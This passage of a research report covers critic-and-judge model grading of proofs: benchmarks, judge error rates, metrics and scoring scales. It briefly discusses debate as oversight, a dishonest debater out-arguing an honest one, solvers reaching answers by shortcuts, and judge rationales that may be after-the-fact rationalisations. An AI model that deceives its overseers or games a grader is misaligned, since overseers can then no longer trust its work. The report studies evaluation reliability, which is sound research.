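# Critic-and-judge checks of model-written reasoning: how to design them and how far to trust them

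## What a critic-and-judge check is

A critic-and-judge check uses language models to grade written reasoning. It splits the work among three models, or three separate runs of one model. The solver gets a problem and writes a step-by-step solution. The critic reads the problem and the solution and reports objections, which are specific claims that a named step is wrong, missing or unclear. The judge reads the solution and the objections and gives a verdict, which is either pass/fail or a score. Papers also call the solver a proposer, prover or generator, and the judge a grader or verifier. Some systems combine the critic and judge into one model.

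The method comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), who asked in *AI safety via debate* how people could supervise a system whose answers are too hard for them to evaluate. They proposed a game in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors, including errors in the other's objections. The proposal assumes that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, which they left to be tested by experiment. In their own small test, two programs argued over a handwritten digit by revealing six of its pixels, and the accuracy of the judge, a weak image classifier, rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The assumption can fail, because a dishonest side can build an argument so long and tangled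 that the honest side has no short reply. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020, as Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) recount in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Later researchers often kept the critic and dropped the rest of the game. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, trace this later work through Saunders and colleagues in 2022 and McAleese and colleagues in 2024, who gave human evaluators model-written critiques, and through Zheng and colleagues, who in 2023 used a model as the judge.

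### Why the final answer is not enough

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a report on a proof-writing model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives two reasons why the easy way to grade a solution, comparing its last line with an answer key, can fail. A solver can reach the right answer through bad logic or lucky errors. And a proof often has no answer to compare, because the problem already states the conclusion and the task is to prove it.

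How often a right answer comes with bad reasoning depends heavily on the problem and the model. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had former olympiad contestants and finalists of national selections grade full solutions to contest problems. When the proof had to be right as well as the answer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied eleven models on hard science and mathematics questions. They judged that between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers credited as correct came from a shortcut such as guessing, numerical search or checking a half-remembered candidate. Among all solutions, right or wrong, such shortcuts appeared in 2.2% for textbook problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard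 expert questions.

Those figures need careful reading, because Ren and colleagues count any solution that avoids the skill under test. One of their cases asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The solver took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until a product matched. This takes little number theory, but multiplying the six primes confirms the answer. So some of the solutions they count use an unwanted method rather than invalid reasoning. On the other hand, their model-based detector missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts had confirmed, so the figures could also be too low.

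In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on synthetic school problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step should use. On problems like those in training, correct answers and valid steps nearly always went together. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid steps, and more than half of those invalid solutions passed every check of format and arithmetic, even though some step used the wrong quantities. The rate probably does not carry over to large commercial models, but I think the kind of error does, since a checker that only redoes the arithmetic will miss it in any model's work.

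The gap may be closing. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that it shrinks for the best and largest models, and Ren and colleagues saw shortcuts decline across successive GPT and Gemini versions. They saw the same decline in Claude models until Opus 4.8, whose shortcut rate was 35.2%, up from its predecessor's 20.4%.

A right answer also makes a flaw harder to spot. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave models written arguments about whether a Python program was correct. The best model identified the actual error 76.8% of the time when the argument reached the wrong verdict, but 40.1% of the time when it reached the right verdict for bad reasons. Human experts dropped too, from 59.6% to 26.4%, but they agreed poorly with each other on the right-verdict cases, so part of the drop may be due to ambiguity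 in the task.

One alternative is to write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, where a computer checks every step. But Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that translating a research proof into such a language still takes a lot of work. Most solutions are written in ordinary prose.

### Three uses

Benchmark builders use model judges to grade solvers. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) gives the judge the problem, a reference solution and a marking scheme (a list of what earns and loses points), and asks for a whole-number score from 0 to 7 and a list of specific errors. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical physics research, withholds full credit for a correct formula alone if the question also asked for its derivation. Model judges are attractive because human grading takes a lot of work. Dekoninck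 and colleagues needed 13 human graders and four weeks to grade about 5,000 proofs. Two graders of the same proof still agreed only 90.4% of the time, which implies that each errs on roughly one proof in twenty.

In training, the judge's score becomes the solver's reward. Shao and colleagues had a model score each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained the solver to raise that score. The judge's mistakes do more damage here than on a benchmark because the solver learns from them. Elasky and colleagues observe that passing a wrong solution is worse than failing a correct one, because it rewards flawed reasoning rather than just withholding a reward.

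Screening is the use closest to research. A model generates many candidate results, the check discards most of them, and human experts read the rest. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project that screened 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems. After expert evaluation, 13 counted as addressed, five by seemingly new solutions and eight by solutions already published. Experts' time is scarce enough to justify the filter. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) needed about 30 specialist referees to grade 39 AI-written solutions to ten research problems. The referees repeatedly found solutions that treated routine parts in meticulous detail but rushed the hardest step, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments".

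### A small worked example

The same habit fits into four lines of school algebra. The claim is that n³ − n is divisible by 24 for every odd whole number n. The solver writes:

1. n³ − n = (n−1)n(n+1).
2. One of any three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by 3.
3. n−1 and n+1 are both even, so their product is divisible by 8.
4. Since 3 and 8 have no common factor, n³ − n is divisible by 24.

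The claim is true, and so is the conclusion of every line, but the "so" in line 3 is not justified. The product of two even numbers is always a multiple of 4 but not always a multiple of 8. For example, 2 × 6 = 12. The solver left out why the product in line 3 is always a multiple of 8. Because n−1 and n+1 are *consecutive* even numbers, one of them is a multiple of 4, and the other supplies the remaining factor of 2.

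Suppose the critic returns two objections. The first is that line 3 does not follow, with 2 × 6 = 12 as evidence. The second is that the claim fails at n = 1, where n³ − n is 0. The second flaw does not exist, because 0 = 24 × 0, so 24 divides 0.

For each objection, the judge decides whether it is true and, if so, whether it invalidates the solution. Nie and colleagues build their system around this decision and sort objections into not real, minor and substantial. The n = 1 objection is not real, and a judge that accepted it would have to fail every proof of the claim, including correct ones.

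The objection to line 3 is valid, and it comes with a witness, the term later sections use for evidence that the judge can check without rereading the whole solution. The judge must still see that 2 × 6 refutes only the inference in line 3. The claim itself is unaffected, because 2 and 6 are not consecutive even numbers and so can never be n−1 and n+1. A careless judge could reject the objection because 2 and 6 never occur in the problem.

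How serious the gap is depends on the grading standard. On Shao and colleagues' scale, sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details earns 0.5. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), an account of grading proofs with AI assistance, a gap that is not central to the proof makes a submission "Partial". A correct proof may omit only steps that follow simply from standard methods. One sentence repairs line 3, which is a reason for leniency. But the factor of 8 is the only part of this problem that takes any thought, and the solver's reason for it is false as a general rule. On a pass/fail scale that requires a complete proof, the solution should fail as written and pass once repaired.

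### Counting the judge's mistakes

A judge makes a false acceptance if it passes the unrepaired solution, and a false rejection if it fails the repaired one, perhaps because it treated the n = 1 objection as valid. Measuring how often each error happens requires a pool of solutions that experts have already marked correct or wrong. If the judge accepts *a* of the correct solutions and rejects *b*, and accepts *c* of the wrong ones and rejects *d*, then *b* is the number of false rejections and *c* the number of false acceptances. The base rate is the share of the pool that is correct, (a+b)/(a+b+c+d). It is 43% in the Open Proof Corpus and can be tiny among attempts at open problems.

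Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either is low. All three can also be calculated for how well the judge recognises wrong solutions, and macro-F1 averages the two F1 scores. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions rejected. Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, adds those two shares and subtracts 1, so a perfect judge gets 1 and a judge that guesses at random gets 0 on average.

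The table applies these to a pool of 100 solutions, 60 of them correct. One judge accepts everything. A more discerning judge accepts 48 of the 60 correct solutions and 10 of the 40 wrong ones. The last column shows the discerning judge on a pool of 1,000 solutions, only 40 of them correct, assuming it accepts correct and wrong solutions at the same rates as before.

| Measure | Formula | Accepts all (60 of 100 correct) | Discerning judge (60 of 100 correct) | Discerning judge (40 of 1,000 correct) |
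|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (a+d)/(a+b+c+d) | 60% | 78% | 75.2% |
| Precision | a/(a+c) | 60% | 82.8% | 11.8% |
| Recall | a/(a+b) | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| F1, correct solutions | 2a/(2a+b+c) | 0.75 | 0.814 | 0.205 |
| F1, wrong solutions | 2d/(2d+b+c) | 0 | 0.732 | 0.853 |
| Macro-F1 | mean of the two F1 scores | 0.375 | 0.773 | 0.529 |
| Balanced accuracy | ½[a/(a+b) + d/(c+d)] | 50% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
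| Youden's J | a/(a+b) + d/(c+d) − 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The judge that accepts everything does no checking, yet it scores 60% on accuracy and 0.75 on F1 for correct solutions. The formula for that F1 does not include *d*. The judge's failure does show up in macro-F1, balanced accuracy and J. Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 because the judges in their experiments tended to agree with the solver, and accuracy would have favoured a judge that defaults to one verdict.

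Macro-F1 still moves with the base rate, though. With 90 correct solutions in the 100, the same idle judge would get 0.474 instead of 0.375, so macro-F1 scores from different pools do not compare directly. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, prefer balanced accuracy or J, which rank judges identically and ignore the base rate. Their argument concerns benchmarks. If a solver's true share of correct solutions is x, the judge will report a share of

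y = (recall) · x + (false acceptance rate) · (1 − x),

where the false acceptance rate is c/(c+d). Subtract this equation for one solver from the same equation for another, and the reported difference is J times the true difference. With J = 0.55, two solvers that are really 20 points apart appear 11 points apart. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing a judge by balanced accuracy found the one that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, against 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

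The argument holds only if the judge errs at the same rates on every solver, and it counts both kinds of error equally. Equal weights suit a leaderboard better than screening, where losing a rare correct result may do far more harm than reading a wrong one. In the last column of the table, experts would read 272 accepted solutions to find 32 correct ones, or 8.5 for each correct one. A judge that rejected everything would be 96% accurate but would find no correct solutions. Nie and colleagues therefore cap the false rejection rate, at 5% for example, and look for the judge that rejects the most wrong solutions within that limit.

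The labels "false positive" and "false negative" are confusing because their meaning depends on what a paper counts as positive. For Elasky and colleagues, a false positive is a wrong solution that the judge endorsed. Ren and colleagues' detector looks for shortcuts, so its false positives are sound solutions wrongly flagged as shortcuts. That detector agreed with experts on 75.4% of solutions, but its J, computed from the paper's counts, is only about 0.44. Swapping which class counts as positive would change the detector's precision and F1, but not its agreement rate or J.

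## Measuring how well a judge grades without a critic

The first step in building a check is to run the judge alone on solutions that experts have already marked, because without that baseline nobody can tell what a critic adds. A critic could help a lot if the judge alone passes 40% of wrong solutions, but if the judge passes only 2%, a critic can do little except cause false rejections. The baseline run should use the same judge model, instructions and background material as the finished check, because changing any of these can shift a judge's results by ten points or more.

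### How experts label the proofs

Five research teams have published sets of model-written proofs with expert marks. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of these sets, ProofBench. It uses 145 problems from six competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest. Three models each wrote one solution to every problem, for 435 in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem from the official solutions, and experts found about 85% of these schemes reasonable. Five experts divided the marking and gave each solution 0 to 7 points. They used the scheme as a guide, so a valid proof by a different route could still earn full marks. More than one expert marked 41% of the solutions. Their marks fell within one point of each other 87.5%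 of the time, and they settled differences by discussion.

For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues asked graders only to judge whether each proof was correct and to give a written reason. Graders could decline proofs outside their expertise. They could also flag a verdict as uncertain, and did so for fewer than 3% of the proofs. After the first few hundred proofs, graders also saw a list of possible faults written by OpenAI's o4-mini, without a verdict. This might have pulled their verdicts towards the model's, so the team compared o4-mini's verdicts with the graders' before and after the change, and found no significant difference in agreement. A team that wants to measure a critic should still keep the critic's output from the graders, who could otherwise miss the same faults as the critic.

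In a Google DeepMind project, Luong, Hwang and colleagues wrote or adapted 60 olympiad problems for IMO-ProofBench (*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, 2025). Experts marked the solutions from 0 to 7, using guidelines for each problem. The team also released IMO-GradingBench, a separate set of 1,000 marked solutions split roughly equally among four quality bands, from correct to incorrect.

The other two sets cover university mathematics. For *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours marking five models' solutions to 272 problems in ten fields. Each expert marked only work close to their own research, on a six-step scale from 0 to 1, where 0.9 or more counts as a pass.

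In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected the most detailed labels, for 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level. Their experts read past the first error, because it is often not fatal, and recorded the first fatal error, any recoverable errors before it, and an explanation. The team chose proofs on which a model's repeated verdicts had disagreed. The set is therefore harder than an ordinary pool, and judges probably make more errors on it than they would in normal use.

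| Set and date of results | Sample | Expert marks | Agreement figure | Direction of judges' errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofBench (2025) | 435 solutions to 145 competition problems | 0–7 | Two experts within one point: 87.5% | Lenient without a marking scheme |
| Open Proof Corpus (2025) | 5,062 proofs for 1,010 problems, mostly from school competitions | Correct or incorrect | Two experts agree: 90.4% | Not visible from the accuracy figures |
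| IMO-ProofBench (2025) | 840 solutions to 60 olympiad problems | 0–7 | Judge and experts correlate at 0.96 (easier half) and 0.93 (harder half), on averages per solver | Both: misses some high-level errors, marks down some unusual proofs |
| QEDBench (February 2026) | Five models' solutions to 272 university problems | Six steps, 0–1 | GPT-5.2 Pro and experts correlate at 0.69, on single solutions | Mostly lenient, harsh in some fields |
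| AdvancedMathBench (July 2026) | 888 university-level proofs | Fatal and recoverable errors, by step | Model that compares named faults agrees with experts: 96.7% | Mostly lenient, but the strictest judges also reject many valid proofs |

### Good averages can hide bad marks

The high correlations for IMO-ProofBench are weak evidence that a judge can grade single solutions accurately, because they compare average marks. Luong and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the solution, a reference solution and the marking guidelines, then averaged its marks for each of 14 solvers and compared those averages with the experts'. On IMO-GradingBench, the judges had to place individual solutions in one of the four bands. The best judge, o3, was right 54.0% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44.3%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

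Part of the gap arises because the judges on IMO-GradingBench were given no reference solution or guidelines. The rest comes from averaging. If a judge's errors on different problems are independent, averaging over 30 problems shrinks them by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. Correlation also ignores constant error, so a judge whose only error was adding the same amount to every solver's average would still score 1. This is fine for ranking solvers on a leaderboard, but a critic-and-judge check has to grade each solution correctly. Luong and colleagues themselves recommend that people confirm individual marks.

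Pass rates can mislead in the same way. In QEDBench, the experts passed 67.7% of the solutions. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2%, the closest of the seven judges, and Gonzalez and colleagues call this the best alignment. But DeepSeek-V3 also passed 39.6% of the solutions that experts failed and failed 12.3% of those they passed. These errors largely cancel in the pass rate (0.677 × 87.7% + 0.323 × 39.6% = 72.2%). GPT-5.2 Pro's pass rate was further from the experts', at 74.1%, but it made fewer errors of both kinds. It passed 38.0% of the solutions that experts failed, and its pass rate implies that it failed about 9% of those they passed.

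Plain accuracy can also make a judge look better than it is. On 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 agreed with the experts 89.3% of the time, Grok 4 88.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85.4%, which led Dekoninck and colleagues to call the best models human-level judges. But only 36% of those proofs were correct, so a judge that rejected every proof would have scored 64%, higher than GPT-4.1's 61.4%.

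### Lenient judges and harsh judges

Most judges in the 2026 studies passed too many wrong proofs. In QEDBench, Llama 4 Maverick had the highest false acceptance rate, at 74.8%. The AdvancedMathBench results from July 2026 include newer models and vary widely between judges. The table converts the rates Kong and colleagues report into this report's terms.

| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection |
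|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort setting) | 26.7% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% |

These judges make different mistakes, so a critic would affect them differently. Claude Opus 4.8 almost never rejected a valid proof but accepted most of the wrong ones, so a critic that points out real faults could help it a great deal. GPT-5.5 rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs. Kong and colleagues sorted 95 of its false rejections by cause and attributed 94 to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. A critic that raises more objections could easily lead GPT-5.5 to reject even more valid proofs.

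Some of the leniency may come from the labels. Kong and colleagues count a proof as correct only if the experts found no errors, even recoverable ones, so passing a proof with one harmless sign error counts as a false acceptance. The same proof might well score 0.9 in QEDBench and pass.

The direction of error also depends on the field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's marks were 0.36 too high on the 0–1 scale, and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's marks were 0.14 too low and Grok 4's were 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in that field accept standard steps without a written derivation, while the models require one. Accuracy can also fall on harder problems. When Dekoninck and colleagues moved from mostly school-level problems to 560 solutions from the Putnam competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 70.9% and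 GPT-5's from 89.3% to 83.6%, while o4-mini's did not change.

A judge's grading error can also depend on which solver wrote the solution. On average in ProofBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own solutions 1.42 points too many and o3's solutions 0.09 too few. A baseline sample should therefore match the work the judge will grade in field, difficulty and solver.

The measurement should also use the current judge. The ProofBench, Open Proof Corpus and IMO-ProofBench results date from 2025 and mostly concern models of the o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generation. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had replaced those models by mid-2026. By December 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had released GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, all stronger than any judge in these studies, so the percentages reported here are probably more out of date than the methods.

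### What a reference solution and a marking scheme add

Ma and colleagues ran six judges on ProofBench with and without two kinds of help: a reference solution, which shows one correct proof, and the marking scheme. The table gives the average distance between the judge's mark and the expert's, in points out of 7. The average bias is in brackets, with a plus sign for leniency.

| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
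|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| o4-mini | 1.91 (+1.57) | 1.50 (+0.95) | 1.23 (+0.31) | 1.37 (+0.76) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

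The marking scheme alone cut the error by 36% to 54%. Adding the reference solution reduced the error further only for o3. The error grew for the other five judges, though often by less than the statistical uncertainty. All six judges gave higher marks, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. This may be because judges use the reference solution to fill gaps in the solver's proof.

Even a strong judge, o3, graded poorly without a marking scheme or reference solution. It came within one point of the expert mark on 49.5% of ProofBench solutions. The median expert mark was 1, according to the conference poster that Ma and colleagues presented in 2026, so a judge that gave every solution a 1 would have been within one point at least half the time. o3 mainly erred by overmarking bad proofs, giving those worth 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 too many. Providing both the marking scheme and the reference solution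 lowered its marks for weak proofs and raised them for strong ones.

Ma and colleagues' table suggests that a marking scheme matters more than the choice of model, at least for the five models other than GPT-4o. They conclude the opposite, that the choice of model matters far more than the context. But the scheme reduced each of those five models' errors by at least 0.6 points, while their errors with the scheme differed by at most 0.28 points, ranging from 1.02 to 1.30. DeepSeek-R1 with a marking scheme also graded more accurately than o3 without one. A team choosing between a better judge and a careful marking scheme should probably start with the scheme.

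A reference solution seems to help much less when the judge only has to mark a proof correct or incorrect. When Dekoninck and colleagues supplied one, accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 points depending on the judge, and none of the changes was statistically significant. This fits with the ProofBench results if grading for partial credit and marking a proof correct or incorrect need different knowledge. A judge awarding partial credit has to know how far the solver got towards a proof, and a reference solution shows the steps of one. But the judge only has to find an error to fail a proof, and a different proof of the same theorem may not help with that.

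However, the judges in the ProofBench results used the same marking schemes as the human graders. When Ma and colleagues generated new schemes, either with the same model and prompt or with a different model, o3's agreement with the experts fell. Part of the gain must therefore come from giving the judge the graders' ideas about which steps deserve points. A team that writes a scheme for a new problem has no expert marks to align it with, so it should expect a smaller gain than the one in the table.

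Changing a rubric's style may make little difference to how well a judge's grades match those of experts. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro two rubrics for every problem. One allowed standard graduate-level theorems, while the other followed an undergraduate course and penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them. The correlation with the experts was 0.69 under the first and 0.67 under the second, and Gonzalez and colleagues infer that the model's own sense of correctness overrides the instructions. However, both rubrics were detailed and the experiment had no condition without one, so it does not contradict the large effect in ProofBench. GPT-5.2 Pro had also drafted both rubrics before the experts revised them, which may have made the rubrics more alike and may have raised the model's correlation with the experts.

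Instructions on how to use the scheme had a smaller effect. The o3 model did best when told to credit valid alternative routes, with an average error of 0.96, compared with 1.10 when told to follow the scheme literally. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better with the literal instructions, perhaps because they otherwise accepted too many steps as equivalent.

Ma and colleagues also had the judge itself do some of a critic's work. In one version, the judge gave a right-or-wrong verdict and a list of errors before giving a mark. This lowered o4-mini's grading error from 1.37 to 1.25 but raised o3's from 0.96 to 1.07. In another, the judge marked the solution, criticised its own assessment and marked again. The changes were small, and o4-mini ended slightly worse than it started. Because the same model played both parts, these results don't show that a separate critic would fail, but they suggest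 that asking a strong judge to look again adds little.

The final grader, ProofGrader, is o3 given the reference solution, the marking scheme and the flexible instructions. It grades each solution five times, and the results are combined into one mark. That mark was within one point of the experts' mark on 77.7% of solutions. The grader's errors included crediting proofs that resembled the marking scheme even though a central claim was false, treating a fatal logical error as a minor gap, deducting points twice for a single flaw, and requiring justification for steps that did not need any. Generous and harsh mistakes were about equally common.

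### Right verdict, wrong reason

AdvancedMathBench directly tests whether the judge rejected a proof for its actual fault, which none of the measures so far shows. A model compares the faults the judge names with the experts' notes. The judge gets no credit for passing a wrong proof, half credit for rejecting it but missing the fatal error, three quarters for finding the fatal error but missing smaller ones, and full credit for finding every relevant error.

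GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the wrong proofs, but its score on them dropped to 55.1% when its reasons were also graded. The average drop across all the judges was 12.3 points, which includes losses for both incomplete and mistaken explanations. The drop would be larger if a rejection on entirely mistaken grounds earned no credit instead of half. Claude Opus 4.8 lost much less, falling from 37.9% to 35.0%. It missed most wrong proofs, but when it rejected one, it had usually found the real problem.

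In one QEDBench algebra problem, the solver had to show that a map leaves every rational number unchanged, but its proof assumed this. The expert gave the proof half marks. All seven judges missed the circularity, and several gave full marks. In another case, the solver wrote that it would prove both directions of a theorem separately, and then its output stopped mid-word. Experts gave it 0, while five judges gave it between 0.5 and 0.75.

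A third case shows that a judge can miss the fault and still give a fairly low mark. The central step of an algorithms proof was a false bound on the number of connected subsets of a graph. GPT-5.2 Pro gave the proof 0.5, which looks suitably strict, but the only problem it mentioned was that the text stopped partway through. If the solver had completed the argument with the same false bound, this judge might have passed it.

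In QEDBench, Gonzalez and colleagues required each judge to output only a score, then showed it that score in a second prompt and asked for a justification. The explanation may therefore be a rationalisation that had no part in producing the score, which makes it weaker evidence than it seems. The scores for the circular and truncated proofs are wrong whether or not the judges' explanations are accurate.

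A judge's wrong reasons for rejecting a proof matter especially in a critic-and-judge check, because the judge rules on specific objections. A judge that often rejects proofs for faults they do not have is likely to accept a critic's false objections too. So the baseline should record which fault the judge names, and the experts who label the proofs need to mark where the fault is.

Training may also help judges give better reasons. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a small open model, in two ways. Rewarding only correct verdicts raised the share of wrong proofs it rejected from 51.6% to 67.3%. Rewarding both correct verdicts and correctly named faults raised it to 72.1%, with about the same rate of false rejections. The test had only 94 proofs, too few to be confident about the five-point difference between the two methods.

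### Whether a smaller model can do the job

A judge may have to read thousands of solutions, so cost matters. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, April 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models. Each model judged whether olympiad-level proofs were correct, without a reference solution or a marking scheme. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were also less consistent. When asked about the same proof three times, they gave the same verdict every time less often than the large models did, with a gap of up to 25 percentage points.

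Nearly all of the accuracy gap came from false acceptances, which the paper calls false negatives. The smaller models made 13.3 points more false acceptances but only 1.1 points more false rejections. They sometimes repeated the solver's flawed argument and agreed with it, or supplied a missing justification themselves without reporting that it was missing.

The choice of prompt could matter more than the choice of model. A prompt that required strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by as much as 27.3 points, because it led the model to reject correct proofs. That drop is more than twice the gap between the best and worst models.

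Naik and colleagues then used a coding agent to search for prompts that would make the small model gpt-oss-120b find specific errors in 140 wrong proofs. The model found nearly all of them across twelve prompts, but only 108 with the best single prompt. The exact counts are uncertain because another model had identified the errors, and the team checked only 15 of its annotations by hand. The result still suggests that the small model could recognise most of the errors when given a suitable prompt.

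The final grading setup used twelve calls with eight different prompts and passed a proof if at least eight calls accepted it. On ProofBench, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, above both large models. Merging the prompts into one long prompt barely helped, and repeating the best single prompt twelve times did worse than using the varied set.

Small models can match large ones on average when given a dozen varied calls, but one well-chosen prompt was not enough. The comparison was uneven because the large models judged with ordinary single prompts and might have improved with the same treatment. On IMO-GradingBench, gpt-oss-120b with all twelve calls still passed 14% of the wrong proofs, against 5% for GPT-5.2 at its high effort setting. That difference could be decisive in training, where false acceptances do the most harm.

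Fine-tuning can also improve a small judge. Dekoninck and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,733 proofs with expert verdicts. Its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 83.8% on similar problems, but only from 72.1% to 75.0% on Putnam problems, which made up very little of the training data.

A team also can't pick a judge by how well it solves problems. On 31 doctoral-level problems, Kong and colleagues found that models that wrote better proofs were better at rejecting wrong ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But the correlation between proof writing and overall judging performance was only 0.21, because some of the strongest solvers graded valid proofs too harshly.

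### Where expert disagreement sets the limit

Experts make mistakes too, and these limit what a labelled sample can show. Suppose the experts' labels are wrong for a share *p* of the proofs, the judge is right about a share *a*, and their errors are independent. The judge and the labels then agree on a share

a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p.

The label error rate *p* is about 5% in the Open Proof Corpus, so even a perfect judge would agree with the labels only 95% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with them 89.3% of the time, which would correspond to a true accuracy of about 94%. A judge can agree with the labels more often than two experts agree with each other (90.4%), because either expert's errors can cause a disagreement.

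The independence assumption is doubtful. Most disagreements between graders arose because one of them had overlooked an error, and an error that one reader overlooks is probably easy for others to overlook, including a model. When the expert misses an error, a judge that also misses it is counted as agreeing, and a judge that finds it is counted as making a false rejection. This is a particular problem when measuring critics, because a critic that finds errors the experts missed will appear to make the judge worse.

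A second expert can correct some of this by rereading the proofs where the judge and the label disagree. Rereading only those would favour the judge, because mistakes shared by the judge and the label would go uncorrected. The second expert should therefore also reread a random sample of the proofs where the two agree.

On a points scale, the limit is less exact. ProofBench experts came within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, and ProofGrader came within one point of the experts' marks 77.7% of the time. Expert disagreement alone does not explain this gap.

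The sample size also limits how precisely we can measure the false acceptance rate. Only wrong proofs count towards that rate, and about 187 of the 292 test proofs from the Open Proof Corpus were wrong. If a judge passes 20% of them, the 95% margin of error is roughly ±6 points. The margin is wider if several proofs answer the same problem, because a judge that misinterprets a problem will tend to misjudge every proof of it.

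## Choosing the scoring scale

A team can compare a judge with experts only if both mark on the same scale and agree on what each level means. The scale also limits how the team can use the marks. It cannot use pass/fail verdicts to rank two correct proofs, and a judge may be unable to make distinctions as fine as a mark out of 100 implies. Proof graders have used pass/fail, a three-level scale, the olympiad's 0 to 7, and QEDBench's six uneven levels. General-purpose judges more often give plain ratings such as 0–5, 1–10 or 0–100.

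### What each level means

A pass/fail scale still requires someone to decide how much a correct proof may leave out. Dekoninck and colleagues told their graders which omissions and how many mistakes to tolerate, to keep them from being too strict. Graders could also flag a verdict as uncertain, which helped most with nearly correct proofs that contained subtle errors.

Shao and colleagues' three-level scale gives those borderline proofs their own category. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses the same levels in an NVIDIA system that reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 IMO. A proof scores 1 if every step is correct and clearly shown, and 0.5 if it is generally correct but has minor errors or omits details. It scores 0 if it contains fatal errors or severe omissions, or does not address the problem. A proof that relies on a result cited from a paper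 without proving it cannot score 1.

For the 0–7 scale, Moshkov and colleagues define every mark:

| Mark | What the solution achieves |
|---|---|
| 7 | A complete proof with no gap that matters |
| 6 | Complete except for one small defect that a few routine lines would repair |
| 5 | Nearly complete, but one important, secondary lemma or case is missing or wrong, and repairing it takes real work |
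| 4 | A correct central framework, but an essential part still needs a significantly new argument |
| 3 | One hard result specific to the problem, with no clear route to the conclusion |
| 2 | Relevant progress that falls short of such a result |
| 1 | A small but genuine step |
| 0 | No relevant correct progress, or everything depends on a false or unjustified premise |

On this scale, marks from 5 to 7 depend on how much repair the proof needs. For marks of 4 and below, the judge adds up what the incomplete solution has proved, rather than starting at 7 and deducting for what it lacks.

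Gonzalez and colleagues defined QEDBench's levels mainly by the kind of mistake:

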